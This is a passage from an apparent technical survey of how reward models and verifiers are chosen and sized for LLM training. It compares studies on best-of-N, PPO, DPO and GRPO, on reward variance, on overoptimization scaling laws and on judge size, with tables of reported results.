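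No fixed split between sampling and verification works well on every task. When Iyengar counted judge calls and sampled answers equally against the budget, using one judge call per answer came within 0.1 points of the best possible split on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA. Using nine calls per answer fell 1.7 points short on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. A plan based on a labelled pilot, with 32 answers per problem, came within 0.1 points of the best split on both.

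Training data from the target domain may be a better use of resources than a larger verifier or more samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), 32B verifiers raised accuracy by 4.2 points over 7B ones, but this result rests on only two training runs at 32B, and no individual comparison was statistically significant. Training on target-domain data added 10 to 11 points at either size.

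## Which test results predict the outcome of training

Test scores predict training results less well than they predict best-of-N results. They can reveal a reward model bad enough to ruin a training run, but they often can't show which of several decent ones will produce the best policy. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, while training also depends on how far apart the model scores those answers and on which policy is learning from the scores.

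### What the correlation studies found

The most direct evidence comes from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Frick and colleagues built to predict how people would rate a policy after training. The first part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. The second has answers that exact checks marked as right or wrong. They calculated seven metrics in seven categories of prompts for the first part, and five metrics on five benchmarks for the second.

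They then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each prompt, they paired the reward model's top answer, as the preferred one, with another drawn at random from its ranking. They trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and a few untrained models.

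| Reward model | Parameters | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 1189 |
| None (the policy before training) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork (Gemma 2) | 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The 44-point gap between first and last place means that users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, including three of the four largest. The rank correlation between parameter count and Arena score is −0.42, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only nine models.

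Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues found that how well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in their test set had almost no relation to those scores. A reward model can get the order of 20 chatbots right on average while misjudging many individual pairs, and DPO learns from individual pairs. Among the tests with exact checks, average accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted the scores fairly well, and maths was the most informative single benchmark.

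A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome of training better than its average did. When Frick and colleagues scored each model by the low end of its results across categories, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training, so a high average doesn't make up for one bad category.

Scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with the Arena results. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on it. Small differences between similarly high scores may mostly reflect how closely developers had tuned their models to the benchmark.

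Nine models are also too few to make the exact figure of 0.77 reliable. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of dozens of combinations of metric and domain inflates the result. DPO is an easy case for prediction because the reward model labels the data once, before training starts, so the policy cannot find and exploit the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

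Wen and colleagues tested PPO directly with the ten reward models described earlier, each of which took a turn as the true measure of quality for the other nine. For each of the 90 pairings, they measured how much of the possible improvement the imperfect substitute delivered:

share of gain = (true score after training on the substitute − starting score) / (true score after training on the true reward − starting score).

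If training on the true reward raises a policy's score from 2 to 6, and training on the substitute raises it from 2 to 5, the substitute's share of the gain is 0.75. Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. In a linear model, accuracy would account for 57% of the variation in best-of-N results and 41% in PPO results. These ten reward models shared a base model, size and training method and differed only in label noise, so the correlation is probably weaker among candidates from several families.

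### Why equally accurate reward models can lead to different results

If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of a rise in its scores is real. Wen and colleagues work out this case by writing the score as r = q + z, where q is the answer's true quality and z is independent noise, both normally distributed. If σ_q and σ_z are their standard deviations, each extra point of score brings on average

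d = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_z²)

points of true quality. Wen and colleagues relate d to accuracy numerically, but there is also a closed form: d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)), with the angle in radians. With an accuracy of 65%, only 21% of a rise in the score is real. The real share is 50% at an accuracy of 75% and 90% at an accuracy of 90%.

The results did not follow this curve closely. With one reward model as the true measure, best-of-N selection by the other models hardly ever reduced true quality, however large N was. With another as the true measure, true quality eventually fell under nearly all the other models, including some that were about as accurate as those in the first case. Pure noise can't cause such a fall, because average true quality would still rise with the score, if only slowly. A fall requires errors that are more common among the highest-scoring answers, such as top scores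 for very long answers. Two reward models can be equally accurate on ordinary pairs but differ greatly in how often they make such errors.

The most informative test pairs also differ between best-of-N and PPO. Wen and colleagues got the best predictions for best-of-N from pairs of a middling answer and a poor one, and for PPO from pairs of one of the policy's top answers and a middling one. PPO training moves the policy towards answers that were rare at the start, so the reward model has to judge the best answers correctly. Calibration error, another common measure, compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. It was nearly useless for predicting the results, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

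### Where benchmark scores stop mattering

Malik and colleagues compared the two uses on a larger scale with RewardBench 2. For best-of-N, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT had written to each prompt. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual recall and other skills. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results was 0.87. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the results best overall, and scores in the maths domain predicted results in both maths and coding well.

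That figure comes from favourable conditions. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made no clear difference, so they settled on a weaker policy. The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

For PPO, they trained the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models. Before training, its average over nine benchmarks was 54.1.

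| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

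Among the nine matched reward models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made no visible difference to PPO results. Benchmark scores had a correlation of −0.26 with PPO results and 0.72 with best-of-N results for the same models. The only evidence that the benchmark predicts PPO results comes from reward models with flipped labels, which no developer would knowingly choose.

The plateau has several possible causes. All nine reward models were trained at least partly on the same preference data. A policy trained on that data with DPO scored 60.3, so about 60 may be the highest score this policy can reach with it. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from several training configurations for each reward model, which could narrow the gap between weaker and stronger ones. A harder task or a longer training run might reveal larger differences.

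The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-N results, but they were among the worst for PPO. The one that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while a matched model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Excluding the three flipped-label models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result across the other 14 is −0.72.

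The Tulu policy and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their post-training, so the mismatch was smaller than it may sound. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained. They don't establish the cause, but reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model higher than other reward models did, so a mismatched reward model may push the policy towards another model's style. The two reward models with the right base but different training prompts also did worse than the matched ones, though by less.

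It is unclear how general this effect is. Only three of the 17 reward models had a mismatched base, and all 17 shared the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment did not test more distant families. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2 7B raised the Llama policy's Arena score by 26 points despite coming from a different family, while the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B brought no gain. DPO may tolerate a mismatch better because the reward model only has to rank a fixed set of answers.

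For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. For filtering and best-of-N, Lu and colleagues found that a verifier from another model family is often better.

Tests designed for the target use may predict training results better than general tests. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences. When the trained policies had to serve those preferences, its scores correlated more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than scores on other benchmarks did.

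### How reward variance limits the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why accuracy predicts so little. Their central quantity is reward variance, the spread of scores over a policy's likely answers to one prompt. For a prompt x, a reward model r and answers y drawn from the policy, it is

Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

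where E is the average over the policy's answers and y′ is a second, independent answer. The last expression shows that reward variance is half the average squared gap between two answers' scores. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so the two quantities can vary independently.

Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, so both are 100% accurate, but their reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.25. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number per answer, the gradient for an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For the good answer, this is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the second. Training with the first reward model therefore starts with an update 50 times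 smaller.

A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. Their theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the maximum answer length, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward used in training. If the variance is eight times smaller, the minimum time doubles, and if it is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Because this is only a lower bound, low variance guarantees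 slow learning but high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

The first consequence is that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. The model may rank every answer correctly but give almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Training can be much faster with a reward model that gets nearly every pair wrong, if that model gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others. The policy then learns to produce that answer, and the order of the rest hardly matters. Razin and colleagues prove versions of this result for almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training. At any given accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

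The second consequence is that the best reward model depends on the policy, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for every policy. For example, a prompt might have two excellent answers, a short proof and a long one. Reward model A gives a high score only to the short proof, and reward model B only to the long one. A policy that often writes the short proof and almost never the long one will learn quickly from A but very slowly from B, because B gives nearly all its answers the same low score. A policy with the opposite habit will learn faster from B.

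Razin and colleagues prove the bound on training time for ordinary language models, but they prove the two consequences only for the simplest kind of policy, in which every possible answer has its own adjustable number. All the proofs assume exact gradients and tiny steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The results don't apply to best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

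### Testing the theory on small models

Razin and colleagues then tested whether reward variance matters in practice. They could not ask people to rate every policy, so they used ArmoRM, an 8B reward model, as the true reward. The starting policy was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on instructions. They trained five reward models on data labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself from 100% down to 0%. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This leaves the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged, so the sixth model has perfect accuracy but low variance.

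| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The variances can be compared because Razin and colleagues first divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over a sample of 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. After this scaling, reward variance is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives scores of 1 and 2 to two answers to one prompt, and 7 and 8 to two answers to another, only 3% of the variation is within prompts. If the scores are 1 and 7 for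 the first prompt and 2 and 8 for the second, the share is 97%. The policy can only learn from variation within prompts, because it determines only the answers.

Training used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model, which had a variance of 0.111, raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models that had higher variance. In the first epochs, training with one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

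After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.507 with accuracy on other models' answers, the usual benchmark measure. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940, was the average of reward variance and accuracy, where accuracy was measured on both the trained model's own answers and other models' answers.

These correlations rest on six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train policies slowly. Much of the apparent harm from accuracy comes from that one model. A confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 would run from about 0.1 to almost 1, and the one for −0.507 would include zero. Four repetitions with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results for variance.

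| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Off-policy accuracy and gain in true reward | Variance plus accuracy and gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.662 | 0.259 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
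| Pythia-1B, scores scaled differently | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

Variance consistently predicted how fast the policy raised the score it was training on, but was much worse at predicting whether the answers improved by the true measure. The combined measure did well in four of the five experiments, which supports the idea that both properties matter. But weighting them equally is arbitrary, and the measure did poorly in the third experiment, where the five ordinary reward models had almost the same variance.

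The true reward in these experiments is also only another model's score. People might have ranked the policies differently, and in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, ArmoRM itself came only fifth out of the nine reward models used for training. The second-to-last experiment in the table partly addresses this by using a different reward model as the true reward.

The runs were also short, and Razin and colleagues measured the correlations after the policy had seen about 4,100 prompts with two answers each. When training continued, the true reward levelled off earlier for policies trained on imperfect reward models than for those trained on the true reward, and it sometimes fell as the policy exploited the models' errors. Accurate reward models also raised the true reward with less change to the policy. High variance therefore helps most in short runs, while accuracy becomes more important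 as training goes on.

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models instead of the artificial one, training six policies with each for two epochs. The table shows the gain in true reward, with the reward models' scores on the original RewardBench in brackets.

| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu 2 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
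| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied with the policy, as the theory predicts. The largest, at 8B, was clearly best for only one policy. The benchmark was a reasonably good predictor, since its top-ranked model was the best teacher for four of the six policies, though its lead on one of those four is within the variation between runs.

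RM-Gemma shows the risk of choosing a reward model by reward variance alone. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and each policy's training score rose the most when RM-Gemma supplied the rewards. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and training with it produced the smallest gain in true reward for four of the six.

### What changes with GRPO

GRPO removes part of the problem because it divides each reward's deviation from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 0.001 shrinks the deviations and the standard deviation equally, so the advantages stay the same. Under GRPO, the artificial reward model in the Pythia experiment would therefore have almost the same effect on training as the true reward. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, with larger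 steps on prompts where the rewards vary little.

A simplified update shows what remains. Suppose each step multiplies an answer's probability by exp(ηr), where r is its score and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average true quality q of the policy's answers then rises at the rate

Cov(r, q) = ρ × SD(r) × SD(q),

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality across the policy's answers to that prompt, and SD is the standard deviation. Without normalisation, a reward model needs both a high correlation and a wide spread. Suppose reward model A has ρ = 0.9 and a spread of 0.1, while B has ρ = 0.5 and a spread of 0.4. The products are 0.09 and 0.20, so the policy learns faster from B. GRPO divides r by its standard deviation, which leaves ρ × SD(q), and A is then ahead by 0.9 to 0.5. This calculation covers only the first step,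 but it suggests that agreement with true quality within each prompt matters more under GRPO than raw variance.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies noise. If four equally good answers get scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500, their advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. The update then pushes the second and third answers apart as hard as if one were right and the other wrong. Similarly, Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant to increase their variance also multiplies the noise in the gradient estimate. Doing so did not change the results in their preliminary tests.

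Dividing can't help when all the scores in a group are equal, so these groups still give the policy no training signal. If a yes-or-no verifier accepts a share p of the policy's answers, a group of G independent answers gets identical verdicts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time and each group has eight answers. A perfect verifier gives equal rewards in 17% of groups. A lenient one that accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones accepts 88% of all answers and gives equal rewards in 36% of groups. Judges that give most answers nearly full marks on a rubric cause the same problem.

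Even in mixed groups, the balance of verdicts affects how much the policy can learn. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the sum of the absolute advantages in a group as 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the share of that group's answers that pass. For eight answers, this is 8 when four pass and 5.3 when only one does. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the sum would be 2Gp(1 − p), or 4 and 1.75, so the division reduces the disadvantage of unbalanced groups but doesn't remove it. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the GRPO gradient for a prompt with yes-or-no rewards is no larger than a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

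Razin and colleagues repeated three of their experiments with GRPO. The table again shows the gain in true reward, with the variation between runs.

| Policy | GRM-Llama 3B | GRM-Gemma 2B | Tulu 2 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.067 ± 0.014 | 0.131 ± 0.002 | 0.101 ± 0.005 | 0.080 ± 0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.281 ± 0.029 | 0.290 ± 0.017 | 0.274 ± 0.013 | 0.279 ± 0.004 |
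| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.159 ± 0.003 | 0.150 ± 0.009 | 0.139 ± 0.002 | 0.140 ± 0.018 |

The best reward model still depended on the policy, but higher variance did not help. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance worked best. Across the four reward models, the correlation between variance and true gain was −0.82 for Pythia-1B, −0.81 for the fine-tuned Llama and −0.09 for the Instruct model. Four reward models are too few to show that variance is harmful, and the differences for the fine-tuned Llama are within the noise. But these runs give no reason to choose a reward model for GRPO by its variance.

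The training method also changed which reward model was best. The 8B Tulu model had a clear lead on the fine-tuned Llama with RLOO but lost it with GRPO. These policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and no comparable experiment shows whether the pattern holds for much larger ones.

### What to measure besides accuracy

The extra measurements need answers from the policy that will be trained, but most need no labels. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with ten answers each, which is enough to compare candidates and takes little compute compared with a training run.

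1. **Accuracy within prompts.** On a labelled part of the sample, measure how well each candidate ranks answers to the same prompt, and look at the weakest category as well as the average. For PPO, include pairs that set very good answers against middling ones.
2. **Spread within prompts.** For PPO or RLOO, divide each candidate's scores by their overall standard deviation, then average the variance within each prompt.
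3. **Groups with equal scores.** For GRPO, draw groups of the size that training will use and count how many get identical scores. *SCOPE-RL* tracks the complement, the share of prompts with non-zero reward variance.
4. **Correlation with quality.** If the labels are graded, calculate the correlation between scores and labels within each prompt. Under GRPO, this is more informative than the raw spread.

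A developer should first discard candidates that are clearly less accurate on the policy's own answers, then use spread or the share of equal groups to choose among the rest. Accuracy comes first because a wide spread only helps if the scores are right. Nobody has established a reliable formula for trading accuracy against spread.

For PPO, a candidate built on the policy's lineage is a better choice than one from another lineage with a slightly higher benchmark score. If the best candidate is from another lineage, it may be worth applying its training recipe to the policy's base model.

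These measurements all describe the policy at the start of training. Repeating them on new answers as training proceeds can show when a verifier has stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

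## Preference training with smaller and larger reward models

When Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models from different families, the larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones. But when reward models come from one family and learn from the same preference data, larger ones usually train better policies, and the policies can train for longer before their answers get worse. How much size helps depends on the task, and a different training recipe can matter more than a tenfold difference in size.

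### How far a policy can go before its answers get worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises too hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels for the whole study would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each smaller model, using PPO or best-of-N, and evaluated the results with the 6B model.

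The reference score rose at first and later fell, even while the smaller model's own score kept rising. To describe these curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the optimised one, and E is the average over π's answers. For best-of-N, this equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 when N is 1,000. With d = √KL, the gain R in the reference score followed two formulas:

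- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the reference score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. For best-of-N, both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell as reward models got larger, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count.

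Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero shows that the reference score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at a distance of 2.7, with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to 4.5 and the gain rises to 1.79. The policy can then move 65% further before the reference score starts to fall, and its maximum gain is 32% larger.

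The benefit of a larger model appears late in training. In this example, the larger model is only 5% ahead at a distance of 1.5, but 20% ahead at 2.7. A short training run can therefore make two sizes look almost equal even though a longer run would show a difference.

A larger reward model also needs enough data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. If so, a developer who trains several sizes with one recipe can compare their losses instead of their parameter counts.

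These experiments used GPT-3-era models, and their largest reward model would now count as small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a 70B reference evaluator and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They mainly studied the effect of the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. At all three sizes, the highest reference score that selection could reach was nearly linear in √(log M).

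They explain this with a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest. The best a policy can do is to find the best answer among those the data cover, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as √(2 log n). The gain therefore has an upper limit:

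gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit, but more data can. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, not by training policies, and a straight line in log M fit almost as well. Either way, if a 70B reward model learned from ten times as many comparisons as a 7B one, part of its advantage would come from the data.

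### Reasoning tasks and general chat

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) measured results with ordinary benchmarks instead of the model that had labelled the data. They trained 9B and 32B reward models on the same mix of chat, maths and programming data, then used each to train a 9B policy from the GLM-4 family. The table shows the policy's average score on two maths benchmarks, one science benchmark and one programming benchmark, calculated here from the published scores. The average was 45.6 before training.

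| Training method | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | 4 | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| PPO | 16 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 48.3 | 49.5 |

The 32B model did better than the 9B model in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 1.7 points with four answers per prompt and by 1.1 to 1.2 points with sixteen. Sampling more answers narrowed the gap, but the 32B model with four answers per prompt still beat the 9B model with sixteen. Hou and colleagues consider a larger reward model cost-effective for such tasks.

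On AlignBench, a benchmark of general chat in Chinese, policies trained with the 9B reward model were clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels. The type of label could explain why the results differed between tasks. For maths and programming, the reward models learned from answers marked right or wrong, while for chat they learned from preferences, on which people often disagree. Extra capacity is more useful when there is a consistent pattern to learn. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, neither size had a consistent advantage.

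Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three of the reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for a policy of about 200B. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, because it started from a higher score. A reward model may therefore improve a large policy by less than the gain measured on a small one.

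### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of reward model sizes while developing Nvidia's reasoning models. They trained reward models from the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct on a mix of 82,000 preference pairs, then used each one to train the same 7B policy with GRPO.

The main test was ArenaHard, in which a judge compares the policy's answers to difficult user questions with those of a baseline model. With style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored much higher without this adjustment than with it, because it had raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model.

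Outside chat, the differences were smaller. On AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems, the 72B reward model led to about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B one, or about one more problem solved. Results on programming benchmarks differed by less than 1%, so a developer who mainly cares about code has little reason to pay for the larger model.

Scores on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0 for the 7B model to 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2, but Wang and colleagues found that a higher score did not necessarily lead to a better ArenaHard result. They suspect that the benchmark is too easy to distinguish between reward models that score above 90, and that susceptibility to flaws such as a preference for long answers matters more. Low scores were still useful as a warning, because reward models with low scores usually produced poorly aligned policies.

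The comparison may overstate the advantage of size, because all four reward models used one training recipe and that recipe suited the 72B model. Training with the 7B model was unstable, and Wang and colleagues found changes that helped:

| Changes when training with the 7B reward model | Last good step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, each answer weighted equally | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
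| The same, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The same changes did not help the 72B reward model, which was tested with a different policy. Part of the benefit of a larger reward model is thus that training works without special care, but careful tuning of a smaller model can provide some of that benefit.

### Judges that answer and judges that reason

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) is the most detailed study of judge size. It covers Qwen3 judges from 0.6B to 14B and Qwen3 policies from 0.6B to 8B on creative writing, where no program can check the answers.

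The experiment had four steps:

1. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32B model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to predict which story had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and became the reference evaluator.
2. The reference evaluator labelled about 21,800 other pairs of stories.
3. These labels trained two kinds of judge at each size. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output A or B. Reasoning judges wrote out their thoughts first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.
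4. Each judge trained a policy through online DPO. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the system dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

Every ten training steps, the reference evaluator compared the policy's stories with others, and Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings. A policy rated g points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)) of comparisons, which is 64% for a 100-point lead.

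The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size, but the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge at its policy's peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
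| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Each setting had only one training run, so the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the comparisons between stories. A second run might have given a different lead.

Larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the peak rating was 1488 for the 4B judge, 1549 for the 8B judge and 1719 for the 14B judge. Larger reasoning judges also trained better policies overall, but the 8B judge (1507) slightly outperformed the 14B judge (1451). Based on a line fitted across all settings, doubling the judge's size raised the rating by an estimated 136 points with answer-only judges and 116 with reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size raised it by an estimated 176 and 119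 points, respectively. These estimates come from 16 runs and may not hold for larger models.

More training could also make a judge less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its own training and used each version to train a policy. The version with a static accuracy of 79.2% trained a better policy than the final version, which had reached 82.3%, so choosing the most accurate checkpoint would have led to a worse policy.

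One possible reason is that static accuracy is measured on stories that people wrote, while training depends on verdicts about stories from a changing policy. Another is that GRPO rewarded only the judge's final verdict, so the judge's reasoning could have been unsound in ways that mattered only on unfamiliar stories. Raychev and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The result also depends heavily on the reference evaluator, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may favor the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges. A different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from both kinds of training and chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%). The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, which neither confirms nor refutes the main finding. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the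 peak began with the same line.

### Why another study favoured reasoning judges

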